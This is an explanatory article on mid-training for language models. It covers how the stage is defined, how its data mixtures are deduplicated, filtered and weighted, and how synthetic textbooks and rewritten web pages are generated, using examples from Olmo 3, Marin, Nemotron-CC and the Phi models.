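# Mid-training and curated data in language models: effects on capability, style, knowledge and alignment

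## What is mid-training?

Mid-training is a stage in making a large language model, the kind of program that underlies ChatGPT and similar assistants. It comes between pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous general collection of web pages, code and papers, and post-training, which turns the model into an assistant. During mid-training the model still learns to predict text, but the data contains less ordinary web text and more mathematics, code, textbook-style explanation, and worked questions and answers. The stage is short compared with pretraining, and in early 2024 few developers had a name for it. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) report in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* that it had become normal in leading models by 2026, but that developers have published little about how they build it.

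### Loss, weights and learning rate

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are often words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. During training, the model processes real text, and the loss measures how much probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. If that probability is $p$, the cross-entropy loss at that position is $-\ln p$. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of 3.0, and a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0. The loss on a body of text is the average over all its positions, so a lower loss means better prediction.

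The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. At each step the training program takes a batch of text and works out the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. It then moves all the weights a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta \, \nabla J(\theta_k)$$

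Here $\theta_k$ stands for the weights after $k$ steps, $J$ for the loss, $\nabla J$ for its gradient and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. (Real training runs use refinements of this rule, but the learning rate plays the same part in them.)

Developers usually change the learning rate during training. Lowering it gradually is called learning-rate decay, or annealing. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes the schedule for the smallest version of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The learning rate rose from zero to 0.0003 over the first 2,000 steps, then fell along a cosine curve towards a tenth of that peak. In mid-training it fell linearly to zero.

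### One model through all the stages

Suppose a model has 32 billion weights and is built to roughly the same plan as Olmo 3, whose training stages Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) documented in *Olmo 3*. Its weights start out random, so it gives each of the 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary about the same tiny probability, and its loss is near 11.5.

The model is then pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens, which took about 44 days for the real Olmo 3 on a cluster of up to 1,024 graphics processors. It picks up grammar, facts, some arithmetic and several programming languages because they help it predict text. The result is a base model, which means any model that has had no post-training. If asked why water boils sooner on a mountain, it may explain, or it may add four more questions as if continuing a school quiz, since both are plausible continuations of the text.

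Olmo 3's mid-training adds 100 billion tokens. The data still includes ordinary web pages, but it has many more passages that derive boiling points from air pressure, and sets of physics problems with full solutions. The model is still trained to predict the next token, with the same loss. Mid-training took about a day and a half, including the time to merge and test two parallel runs. Long-context extension, which trains the model on long documents so that it can process more text at once, in this case about 65,000 tokens, took another day.

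Post-training, which took about nine days for Olmo 3, has several parts. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example prompts with the desired responses. The loss is again cross-entropy, but developers usually compute it only on the response tokens. Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and shifts probability from the worse response to the better one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a checking program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. By the end, the model answers the question about the mountain with an explanation addressed to the person who asked.

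### A working definition

Developers used the word "mid-training" for some time without agreeing on what it covered. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, settled on a working definition for their experiments: an intermediate phase between pretraining and post-training, on data more specialised than the general corpus, with some of the general data still in the mixture. In size it typically falls between its neighbours:

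$$|D_{\text{pre}}| > |D_{\text{mid}}| > |D_{\text{target}}|$$

where $D_{\text{target}}$ is the data for post-training. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, fits the ordering well, with 15.1 trillion tokens of pretraining, about 1.9 trillion of mid-training and 330 billion of SFT.

The general text kept in the mixture, called replay data, is meant to limit forgetting. Liu and colleagues measure forgetting as the rise in loss on held-out web pages from the original corpus between the start and end of post-training. After fine-tuning, their models of one billion weights had losses on web text of about 3.1, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of 1 in 22. Losses mostly differed by a few hundredths between training recipes.

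This definition also uses replay to separate mid-training from continued pretraining, which includes no general data. In one of their comparisons, the mid-training mixture was 20% code and 80% web text, and the continued-pretraining mixture was all code. In *Notes on Midtraining*, Wolfe (2026) instead describes mid-training as a stage that a developer plans as part of building a model, while continued pretraining usually means taking a finished base model, often someone else's, and specialising it. He concedes that the boundary is blurry, as Composer 2, a coding model from Cursor, shows. Cursor started from another developer's model, Kimi K2.5, and calls its further training continued pretraining, but Singhal and colleagues list Composer 2 among the models with a mid-training stage.

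Curriculum learning first meant ordering training examples from easy to hard, but the term now covers any deliberate ordering of data. Mid-training is a coarse form of it, since developers order whole data mixtures and shuffle the examples within each one.

Annealing refers to a change in the learning rate, and mid-training to a change in the data. Developers so often make both changes together that the terms have partly merged. *ReMiT* (2026), a paper on guiding this stage with reinforcement learning, treats them as two names for one phase. But either can happen without the other. OLMo 2's learning rate fell throughout pretraining while the data mixture stayed the same. When Singhal and colleagues mid-trained NVIDIA's Nemotron models, they drew only a fifth of the tokens from the old pretraining mixture but held the learning rate constant after a brief warmup.

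Long-context extension is the hardest related process to distinguish from mid-training. Ettinger and colleagues run it as a separate stage after mid-training. In *K2-Horizon* it is part of mid-training, during which the training sequences grow from 32,000 to 512,000 tokens over four steps. NVIDIA's recipe mid-trains on sequences of 256,000 tokens, long enough for a whole code repository, but NVIDIA still recommends a final long-context stage afterwards.

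### Two surveys, two boundaries

Two surveys of mid-training appeared in October 2025. In one of them, *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) criticize the inconsistent use of the term. They point out that the developers of phi-3.5 used it for adding multilingual and long-context data, those of Yi-Lightning for a controlled shift in the data, and those of OLMo 2 for annealing combined with a new data mixture. They define mid-training by its objective and purpose, as training that keeps the next-token objective and a share of the pretraining data, strengthens chosen abilities, and prepares the model for post-training.

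Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, instead define mid-training in terms of optimisation, as a series of annealing-style phases before SFT. They divide the subject into data, learning-rate schedules and context length. Their table of mid-trained models includes DeepSeek-V3, although by their account it had no annealing phase, only two rounds of context extension with 60 billion tokens each. Under Olmo 3's division of stages, DeepSeek-V3 would have had no mid-training.

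Both surveys list question-answer and instruction-response pairs as regular ingredients of mid-training. Ettinger and colleagues included such data in Olmo 3's mid-training, along with written-out reasoning, to prepare the model for post-training. Neither survey counts RL as mid-training. Tu and colleagues assign both SFT and RL to post-training because their objectives differ from that of mid-training. IBM Research's *How an extra training step can unlock AI’s reasoning power* also treats mid-training and RL as distinct stages that cannot replace each other.

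Mid-training overlaps with SFT. Both train the model to predict tokens, and both can use the same kind of conversations. In practice, they differ mostly in how much of the data such conversations make up. Singhal and colleagues limit chat-formatted records of AI agents at work to 10–15% of the mixture, because they worry that a larger share would amount to a very long SFT stage and leave the model less able to gain from RL. As is common in SFT, they also exclude the replies of software tools from the loss. The mid-training set in *EngGPT2* (2026) is even closer to SFT. It consists of public post-training and reasoning collections, and without the label a reader might well call it fine-tuning. Two results credited to "mid-training" may therefore not be comparable, so it helps to check what each mixture contained and how much general text remained.

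### From annealing phase to standard stage

The practice is older than the name, but its modern form took shape in 2024. MiniCPM, a small model released that April, trained on a trillion tokens at a constant learning rate and then on 20 billion more while the rate fell quickly. Its developers saved their best sources, including instruction data, for that last phase. Meta's Llama 3 followed in July. According to Mo and colleagues, its largest version trained on about 15 trillion tokens, including 800 billion to lengthen the context and only a final 40 million for annealing on the highest-quality sources. Later models used far more tokens for this last step.

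OpenAI was using the term publicly by April 2024. *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) lists "domain-specific mid-training" as part of how the company built a case law model for the legal firm Harvey, with the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of added data. Walsh and colleagues say in a footnote that they took the term from OpenAI and from a report on Microsoft's Phi models. Their OLMo 2 did much to establish the term's meaning in open research, because they released the mid-training data along with the model. They also ran the mid-training stage several times, with the data in a different random order each time, and averaged the resulting weights.

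In 2025 mid-training became more common and used more data. Tu and colleagues list sixteen models from April 2024 to September 2025 that had a mid-training stage, at least in hindsight. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 30 trillion general tokens, then on 5 trillion richer in science, code and reasoning. The second stage alone used more text than the smallest OLMo 2 was trained on in total. Reports from 2026 describe mid-training as routine, but some accounts of training still omit it. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for example, goes straight from pretraining to fine-tuning when it lists the main steps of a basic pipeline.

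Developers' own reports put the sizes as follows. Where a team merged several runs, the count covers all of them.

| Model | Pretraining tokens | Mid-training tokens | Mid-training relative to pretraining | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B | 6.06 trillion | 600 billion (four runs) | 10% | Walsh and colleagues |
| Olmo 3 32B | 5.5 trillion | 200 billion (two runs) | 4% | Ettinger and colleagues |
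| K2-Horizon 375B | 15.1 trillion | about 1.9 trillion, with context extension | 13% | *K2-Horizon* |
| K2-Horizon 0.9B | 5.03 trillion | about 0.6 trillion | 12% | *K2-Horizon* |

NVIDIA's runs fall in the same range, with 500 billion tokens for the smaller of its two models and 280 billion for the larger. Small research models can depart from this pattern. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a study of models that reuse the same layers several times, uses 210 billion tokens for pretraining and 100 billion for mid-training. Instruction collections are among the largest components of the mid-training data.

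### What follows from having such a stage

Developers add mid-training to make a model more capable, so the first question is what abilities it adds and in which subjects. But a mixture heavy with textbooks, solved problems and text written by other models also has a tone and a set of assumed facts, and it sometimes portrays how an AI system behaves. A second question is therefore what style, beliefs and behavior the model learns from this data, whether or not developers intended it.

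Post-training works directly on the model's behaviour and might strengthen, hide or erase the abilities and habits the model acquired earlier. For ability, at least, one cannot tell which will happen by testing the base model. Singhal and colleagues found that their base-model measures improved with mid-training but did not reliably track how well the models did after post-training. They therefore gave identical SFT to the mid-trained model and the model it started from, and only then compared the two.

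## How is the data for mid-training chosen?

Developers usually select a mid-training mixture from a much larger pool. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues gathered 2.19 trillion tokens of candidate text and used 100 billion. To choose the mixture, developers remove duplicates and benchmark answers, score the remaining documents for quality, label them by topic, decide how heavily to sample each group, and test the result in short training runs.

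Most of these steps come from pretraining, where they are often easiest to follow. A recent example is Datakit, the pretraining data pipeline of Marin, a project that develops language models in public. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how Datakit turns 152 open datasets into a single mixture. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that Marin started training a model with 535 billion weights on 18 trillion tokens in August 2026.

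### Removing duplicates and benchmark answers

Datakit's sources contain 18.71 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens. Most of the text comes from a few organisations, which drew on the same public web crawls, so the datasets overlap. Deduplicating across all of them removed 2.33 billion documents and 2.13 trillion tokens.

Olmo 3's web data started out rawer and shrank much more. Deleting exact copies cut 38.7 billion pages to 12.8 billion, and deleting near-copies, such as the same article under a different site header, left 9.8 billion. A last pass removed long passages that recurred across pages. Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge that this has a drawback, because pages that many sites copy tend to be slightly better than average. They planned to remove all repetition first and then deliberately repeat the best documents.

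Decontamination means removing benchmark answers from the training data, because if a model has trained on a test's questions, its score may reflect memory. Datakit drops any document that shares an exact 13-word sequence with a benchmark, which removed another 13.66 billion tokens and left about 23.1 trillion. Olmo 3's tool checks short word sequences at regular intervals. When one matches a benchmark, the tool compares the surrounding text and discards the document if enough of that matches too. Ettinger and colleagues focused decontamination on mid-training data because earlier studies suggest that models memorise most strongly near the end of training.

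They found whole test and validation sets in their sources, many of them in Flan, an older collection of language tasks rewritten as instructions. To measure the effect, they ran mid-training with and without the leaked material. The leaks raised scores on some benchmarks, including the reading test DROP. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the model did better without the leak, even though the leaked data contained the entire benchmark. The same leak had earlier entered the training data for Marin's 32-billion-weight model through a stored copy of the Allen Institute's mid-training data. Marin's developers attribute the effect to the leaked problems being laid out differently from the test.

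Word matching has an obvious limit: a paraphrased question gets through.

### What a quality classifier measures

Having a large language model read trillions of tokens would cost too much, so developers have it grade a sample, then train a much cheaper classifier to predict its grades. Hugging Face built FineWeb-Edu, a widely used set of web pages, this way. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that the developers asked Llama 3 to grade 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The prompt, which *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reuses for other languages, tells the model to add points one at a time. A page earns the first point for some basic information on an educational topic, even if it also contains advertisements. It earns the third for introducing key concepts from school curricula, and the fifth for being outstanding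 teaching material. The prompt focuses on school-level knowledge because Llama might otherwise have favoured highly technical pages.

The classifier converts each page $x$ into an embedding $e(x)$, a list of numbers that summarises its content, and predicts the grade with a linear formula:

$$\hat{s}(x) = a \cdot e(x) + b$$

The developers fitted $a$ and $b$ to 410,000 of the grades. They rounded each prediction to a whole number and kept pages that scored at least 3, so a raw prediction of 2.5 was enough. On the other 50,000 pages, the classifier's choices matched Llama's with an F1 score, which counts both wrongly kept and wrongly dropped pages, of 82%. This score measures agreement with Llama's grades, which may be wrong.

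With a threshold of 3, the filter keeps 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, while *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that a threshold of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion. The developers chose 3 as the best compromise between tests of knowledge and reasoning and tests such as HellaSwag, which asks how an everyday scene continues.

*DataComp-LM* (2024) describes how a research collaboration filtered web pages for its DCLM dataset without using grades. The researchers trained fastText, a small and very fast text classifier, to distinguish about 200,000 positive examples from as many ordinary web pages. The positives came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and responses, and from popular answers on a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers then scored the whole corpus with the classifier and kept the top 10%.

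They also tried more traditional positive examples. With Wikipedia, the model averaged 35.7 on the project's core set of tests, against 41.0 with the instructions and Reddit answers. Keeping the top 20% instead of the top 10% lowered the score from 41.0 to 38.7.

Both filters therefore select for a genre. A well-edited newspaper report on a council's vote to close a library is accurate and clear, but neither filter is likely to rate it highly, because it does not introduce a concept from a school curriculum, answer a question or follow an instruction. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) found that a classifier trained like DCLM's gave many well-formed, informative documents a 0% chance of being high-quality, and news articles seemed to be especially affected. News is common among the ordinary web pages used as negative examples and rare among the positive examples, so the classifier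 can lower its error by treating the news format itself as a sign of low quality.

FineWeb-Edu's classifier responds to style as well. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) rephrased web pages in Wikipedia's style, and the scores rose in all 26 subject areas tested. People also graded pages using the original instructions, and their grades averaged 0.77 points below the language model's. But these were pages whose scores had changed most after rephrasing, so the gap on ordinary pages could be smaller.

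Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3's classifier on DCLM's positive examples plus two collections of conversations with chatbots, so a web page now scores well partly for resembling an exchange with an AI assistant. *MiniCPM4* (2025) describes a broader set of positive examples, with educational pages and synthetic textbooks alongside instruction data. But its developers then retrained the classifier on its own selections, which could strengthen any preferences it started with.

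### Topics, weights and repetition

Selecting by quality score alone would let the most common high-scoring topics dominate, so developers usually sort documents by topic too. For Olmo 3's pretraining, Ettinger and colleagues divided web pages into 24 topics and each topic into 20 quality tiers, which makes 480 groups. The topic labels come from WebOrganizer, introduced in *Organize the Web* (2025). WebOrganizer can also sort pages by format, but Ettinger and colleagues used only the topics. Format therefore affected the selection mainly through the quality score, where its effect is hard to see or adjust.

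Datakit sorts data into 200 buckets, using 40 topics and five quality bands. It sets the quality thresholds separately for types of content such as code, prose and mathematics, so a page of algebra does not have to meet the same threshold as an essay.

The developer then gives each group a sampling weight, its share of the tokens in training. If a stage has $T$ tokens in total, and a source with $N_i$ distinct tokens has weight $w_i$, the model reads that source

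$$r_i = \frac{w_i T}{N_i}$$

times. In a stage of 100 billion tokens, a 10-billion-token mathematics set with a weight of 20% supplies 20 billion tokens, so the model reads it twice. *Introspective X Training* (2026) contains a real case. Its researchers took a version of Olmo 3's mid-training mixture and roughly doubled the weight of one 5.9-billion-token mathematics source, from 5.54% to 11.7%. The model read that source 2.11 times, while a cut in the weight of ordinary web text meant that it read only about a third of that source.

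Repeating data does little harm at first, but the benefit shrinks. On a second pass the model already predicts the text somewhat better, so it has less to learn, and after many passes it may memorise wording without improving on anything new. In Olmo 3's pretraining, Ettinger and colleagues limited each source to roughly four to seven passes. Walsh and colleagues repeated OLMo 2's mathematics data twice in a 100-billion-token mixture and four times in a 300-billion-token one.

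The limit on repetition also depends on what other data is available. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) reports that ten passes over DCLM's filtered data beat one pass over a collection ten times larger and less strictly filtered. This required adjusting the weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's weights towards zero and discourages memorisation. The result does not mean that a tenth pass is as good as fresh text of the same quality.

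Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, warn that very strict filtering can leave so little text that a model must train on it dozens of times, which works worse than using a larger set of lower average quality. They also suggest that large models have enough spare capacity to cope with poor text, but this is a conjecture because their experiments used small models. In those experiments, better data between 2019 and 2025 made training 12 times more efficient, while better models made it 3.7 times more efficient.

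Mid-training is short enough that developers can often avoid repeating data within it. Olmo 3's developers used each mid-training source at most about once. But the web pages came from the same high-scoring groups that they had repeated in pretraining, so the model may already have been trained on some of those pages several times.

### How test anneals shaped the Dolmino mixture

Ettinger and colleagues call Olmo 3's mid-training data the Dolma 3 Dolmino Mix. Its sources and their shares of the 100 billion tokens are as follows.

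| Kind of data | Share | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 27.5% | Common Crawl, high-scoring pages (22.5%); a separate crawl of science-heavy sites (5.0%) |
| Code | 20.0% | Stack-Edu, from public repositories (10.0%); CraneCode, rewritten Python (10.0%) |
| Mathematics | 19.2% | Dolmino Math, from OLMo 2 (10.7%); CraneMath (5.6%); MegaMatt (1.7%); TinyMATH, in two forms (1.1%) |
| Questions and answers | 13.9% | Reddit to Flashcards (5.9%); Nemotron synthetic questions (5.0%); Wiki to RCQA (3.0%) |
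| Written-out reasoning | 8.3% | Nine sets, the largest of them QWQ Reasoning Traces and General Reasoning Mix (1.9% each) |
| Instructions | 6.1% | Flan (5.0%); Tülu 3 (1.1%) |
| Academic PDFs | 5.0% | High-scoring scientific documents |

The developers label about 58% of these tokens as synthetic, meaning that a program or another language model wrote or rewrote them. Ordinary web pages and PDFs make up about a third and serve mainly as replay data.

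The developers chose datasets for the mixture using short test runs they call microanneals. In the standard version, they continued training a partly trained model on 5 billion tokens from the candidate dataset and 5 billion from the web, while lowering the learning rate. A second run used 10 billion tokens of web text alone. The difference between the two models estimates what the candidate adds beyond more training on web text.

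For mathematics, the team considered 25 sources in 80 such runs and chose five. They measured gains against the model before the test anneal, so the gains include any improvement that extra training and a falling learning rate would have brought anyway. SwallowMath, a set of rewritten mathematics pages, tested well but had licensing restrictions, so the team used its prompt with a different language model to make CraneMath.

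The team included some sources even though they lowered scores on some tests. Reddit to Flashcards, which turns forum threads into multiple-choice questions, raised accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, from 55.6% to 58.8% but lowered GSM8K from 22.4% to 21.2%. The team also used tests to decide how to format the data. They removed the special markers that chat systems put around each turn from the instruction data because the model had copied the markers into its answers, which the scoring program could then no longer read, and GSM8K had fallen from 49.4% to zero.

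The team then tested promising sources in full 100-billion-token trials, in five main rounds. After each trial, they could give the model a quick round of supervised fine-tuning and test it again. Between the first and fifth rounds, the average base-model score rose from 49.7 to 53.1, and the average after fine-tuning rose from 35.2 to 37.3. The two measures improved together here, although Singhal and colleagues found that base-model scores can mislead.

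The trials also showed that no mixture was best at everything. One with extra mathematics, code and reasoning data but no question-answer or instruction data scored 60.8 on mathematics and 69.6 on non-science multiple choice. A mixture weighted the other way scored 27.5 and 78.1. The final mixture scored 57.3 and 77.4, a good compromise, but Ettinger and colleagues still had to decide how much each ability mattered.

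### Predicting the best mixture from small runs

Testing sources one at a time becomes impractical with 200 buckets. Marin instead trained just over 1,000 small models, each on a mixture with different sampling weights. It then fitted a regression, a formula that estimates benchmark performance from the weights, and used it to guide the final mixture. The regression lets Datakit compare mixtures without training a model on each one.

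Ettinger and colleagues describe a similar procedure for Olmo 3's pretraining in more detail. They trained models of 30 million weights on 3 billion tokens each, with about five models for every data group. Models this small often guess at random on multiple-choice tests. The team therefore measured how much probability each model gave to the correct answer, in bits per byte of answer text, where lower is better. They fitted one regression $\hat{b}_j$ for each of $M$ tasks and searched for the weights with the lowest predicted average:

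$$\min_{w} \; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \hat{b}_j(w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i w_i = 1, \quad \frac{w_i T}{N_i} \le r_{\max}$$

The last condition limits repetition. For web text, the search gave science, mathematics and software much larger shares than they naturally have. In models with one billion weights, the new mixture improved results on most of the 54 tasks and made them slightly worse on 13. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) reports that its published version of the method did 12% better on later tasks than no mixing.

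The best data weights for one training stage may not suit the next. When the team tried the optimised weights for web topics in mid-training, they found no improvement over the natural proportions and went back to those. They therefore chose the shares in the Dolmino mixture using test anneals and judgment, not regression.

### The limits of tuning to benchmarks

All these methods optimise only what someone measures. The regression ranks two mixtures with the same predicted scores equally, even if one would make the model wordier or more inclined to flatter users. A trait that tends to accompany benchmark-like text can also become more common in the mixture without anyone choosing it.

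The choice of tests changes the outcome. When Ettinger and colleagues shifted the emphasis of their test suite to question answering, mathematics or coding, the search returned different mixtures, each better at the favoured ability. The DCLM experiments also support this. Adding Wikipedia, books and similar sources improved weaker web datasets but lowered the average score of DCLM's own filtered data from 31.1 to 29.9. The drop means that those sources, in those proportions, helped less on that set of tests than the text they replaced, but it is little evidence of whether Wikipedia is well written or reliable.

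Developers can aim at a benchmark without copying it, so decontamination does not solve this problem. The Olmo team made the TinyMATH dataset to raise scores on MATH, a competition mathematics benchmark. For each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, the team generated 100 similar new ones. Training on these problems may well teach mathematics, but it makes a higher MATH score weaker evidence of general ability. As a safeguard, the team kept four benchmarks out of development. These test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, so they can reveal overfitting to particular tests but not changes in the model's style or behavior.

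Few of the measurements used to choose data cover style or conduct. Olmo 3's base-model suite includes prediction of chat conversations, and one of the sixteen tests in its post-training suite is a chat benchmark. The FineWeb paper acknowledges evaluating only on academic benchmarks, without any instruction tuning or alignment, and the DCLM paper lists safety and fairness among directions still to explore.

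### What developers disclose

Outsiders can check these choices only if developers publish them. Mo and colleagues list five models whose developers name their mid-training datasets: MiniCPM, Zamba, MAP-Neo, OLMo 2 and SmolLM2. Other developers describe their data broadly. Meta reported that Llama 3's overall mixture was 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text, but didn't give a breakdown for the annealing phase. Apple, which keeps its main models closed, disclosed a trillion-token annealing stage with less low-quality web text and more code and mathematics.

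Publishing checkpoints lets other groups run their own tests. *KletterMix* (2026) started from Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model as it stood before mid-training and ran five anneals of about 12 billion tokens each, changing only how much of an existing mixture was replaced with its German data. The experiment needed only one machine with eight GPUs.

No such test is possible for the leading closed models. OpenAI and Anthropic generally name only broad categories of data, such as public web pages, licensed material, user data and synthetic data, without giving each category's share or breaking the data down by training stage. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template for this summary, released in July 2025, covers approximate data sizes, large public datasets, the most heavily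 scraped web domains and any use of synthetic data. It does not include sampling weights, so a provider can complete it without revealing how its mid-training mixture differs from its pretraining data.

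## How are synthetic textbooks and rewritten documents made?

Most of the text in Olmo 3's mid-training mixture was synthetic, and some developers also use synthetic text heavily in pretraining. DatologyAI, which sells data curation, says in *Eating the Rainbow* that it helped Arcee AI build a 20-trillion-token corpus for its Trinity models, about half of it synthetic.

A developer can ask a language model to write about a topic from scratch, rewrite an existing document in another form, or turn a document into a summary or a set of questions and answers. Each pipeline needs a seed (the topic or document that each new text starts from), a prompt, a generator (the model that writes the text), and a way to filter out bad results. The developer then decides how much of the output to mix with ordinary text. Some developers also generate documents about how an AI should behave, but the comparisons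 below concern ability.

An invented post from a gardening blog makes the differences easier to see:

> I lost most of the tomatoes again, for the third year running in that bed. The lower leaves went yellow on one side, then whole plants flopped at noon and picked up overnight. I cut a stem and it was brown inside. Ines next door thinks it's fusarium and says to keep tomatoes out of there for five years. I'm not convinced, but I'll try lettuce.

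### Textbooks from a list of topics

Microsoft's Phi models made synthetic textbooks well known. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes phi-1, a small coding model trained on 6 billion tokens of filtered web data and 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. The model solved 50.6% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, at the first attempt. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) describes its successor, phi-1.5, which relied much more on synthetic text. Its developers used 20,000 topics as seeds to generate about 20 billion tokens on science, daily life and common sense. The only training data not written by a model was 6 billion tokens of code.

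Hugging Face's Cosmopedia is an open dataset of the same kind. Its developers grouped web pages by topic and used them to build prompts for textbooks, blog posts and stories aimed at different audiences. The open model Mixtral 8x7B generated about 25 billion tokens from these prompts, using more than 10,000 GPU-hours. The project's documentation, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, lists deduplication and decontamination as the next steps.

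*On the Diversity of Synthetic Data* (2024) includes a typical prompt. The prompt contains a topic, subtopics, keywords and a list of possible readers, from which the generating model must pick the most suitable. The model must then write three to five passages of increasing detail, with specific examples, and finish with a multiple-choice question on the hardest ideas.

A pipeline like this might take only the topic, "soil-borne plant diseases", from the gardening post. The generator would write the chapter from what it learned in its own training. It might explain that a fungus enters through the roots and clogs the vessels that carry water up the stem, which is why the plants wilt in the midday heat, though the post mentions none of this. The chapter would leave out the three bad years, Ines and the writer's doubts. There would also be no source to check the chapter against, so if the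 generator were wrong about how long the fungus survives in soil, the student model (the one that trains on the chapter) could learn the error.

By Phi-4, Microsoft had partly moved towards basing its synthetic data on existing sources. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes 50 types of synthetic dataset, about 400 billion tokens in all, for pretraining and mid-training. Many started from excerpts of web pages, books and code, which a model rewrote in several steps. The developers also ran the synthetic code against tests, a check that has no easy equivalent for essays.

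### Rewriting a source page

Rewriting also uses pages that a strict filter would throw away. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Nemotron-CC* that filters as strict as those of FineWeb-Edu and DCLM leave too little text for training runs of 15 trillion tokens. NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC dataset therefore combines gentler filtering with rewritten text.

The approach goes back to WRAP (Web Rephrase Augmented Pre-training) in 2024. WRAP used a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite short passages as very simple text, Wikipedia-like text, dense and abstract text, or questions and answers. A student model then trained on both the rewrites and the original pages. *BeyondWeb* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues at DatologyAI, 2025) reports that WRAP made pretraining more than three times faster. It also lists Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers have reported substantial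 use of rephrasing or gains from it.

Prompts for rewriting range from one sentence to a page. Nemotron-CC's Wikipedia prompt is just a request for a paraphrase in the kind of English found on Wikipedia. The prompt for REWIRE, a 2025 dataset built from lower-quality pages, describes the page as a draft by an AI assistant and instructs the generator to plan improvements as an expert would, then write a better version.

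The Wikipedia prompt might turn the gardening post into this:

> Tomatoes grown in the same bed for three consecutive years may develop fusarium wilt. The lower leaves turn yellow on one side, and the plants wilt at midday but recover overnight. The inside of the stem turns brown. Tomatoes should not be planted in affected soil for five years.

The rewrite keeps the symptoms in the right order, but it presents Ines's guess as a diagnosis and omits the gardener's doubt about it. Rewrites also tend to be shorter than the originals. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), Wikipedia-style versions averaged 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for the originals, partly because the researchers capped the output at 1,024. They made several rewrites of each page and also included the originals in the synthetic stream, so the full text was still available.

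### Pulling out summaries and questions

Nemotron-CC prompts a model to write up to eight question-answer pairs about the facts in a page, in varied forms such as yes/no, multiple-choice and comparison questions. Other prompts in the same set are for writing a list of facts or a condensed version, and include instructions to keep to what the text contains.

A generator might turn the gardening post into question-answer pairs, asking what the inside of the stem looked like ("brown") and how long Ines advised keeping tomatoes out of the bed ("five years"). These pairs keep the attribution to Ines, which the rewrite lost, but they omit the sequence of symptoms unless a question covers it. A one-line summary would omit more, and the student model cannot learn the omitted details from it.

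Some prompts require content that the source doesn't contain. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) had a generator turn web pages into mathematical word problems with solutions. From an article about the architect Paul Revere Williams, it produced a question about who he was and a short biography labelled as the solution, with no calculation.

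### Which forms help

Niklaus and colleagues, most of them at Hugging Face, ran the broadest comparison of prompts. They trained models of 1.2 billion weights from scratch on 21 billion tokens. Half of the text came from FineWeb pages with high educational scores, and the other half was synthetic, made by a small model, Gemma 3 1B, that rewrote pages from the same set. The scores below are averages over 12 benchmarks.

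| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mathematical word problems | 15.31 |
| Tables, each with a question | 14.83 |
| Question-answer pairs (Nemotron-CC) | 14.58 |
| Lists of frequently asked questions | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 14.30 |
| *DCLM web pages, no synthetic text* | 13.77 |
| Continuations of the page | 13.73 |
| Expert rewrites (REWIRE) | 13.72 |
| Condensed versions (Nemotron-CC) | 13.17 |
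| Wikipedia-style rewrites (Nemotron-CC) | 13.14 |
| Lists of facts (Nemotron-CC) | 13.11 |
| Summaries | 13.01 |
| *High-scoring FineWeb pages, no synthetic text* | 11.82 |
| Textbook-like passages (Nemotron-CC) | 11.81 |

Niklaus and colleagues compare everything with DCLM and conclude that most plain rewriting adds little. That seems a bit harsh, because the synthetic mixtures contained no DCLM text. All but one form of rewriting helped when compared with the original FineWeb pages. Still, a developer who could switch to a better web corpus would gain about as much as from Wikipedia-style rewriting.

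The most successful forms also closely resemble tests. With a better generator, the table format raised scores on SQuAD, a reading test with short answers, by almost 19 points over DCLM, but it lowered scores on HellaSwag from 9.25 to 7.66. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing good data with data in the format of the benchmark. They also found that, for all four of their own formats, mixing synthetic text with ordinary web text worked better than using synthetic text alone. For tutorials, the mixture scored 14.30 and synthetic text alone scored 12.32.

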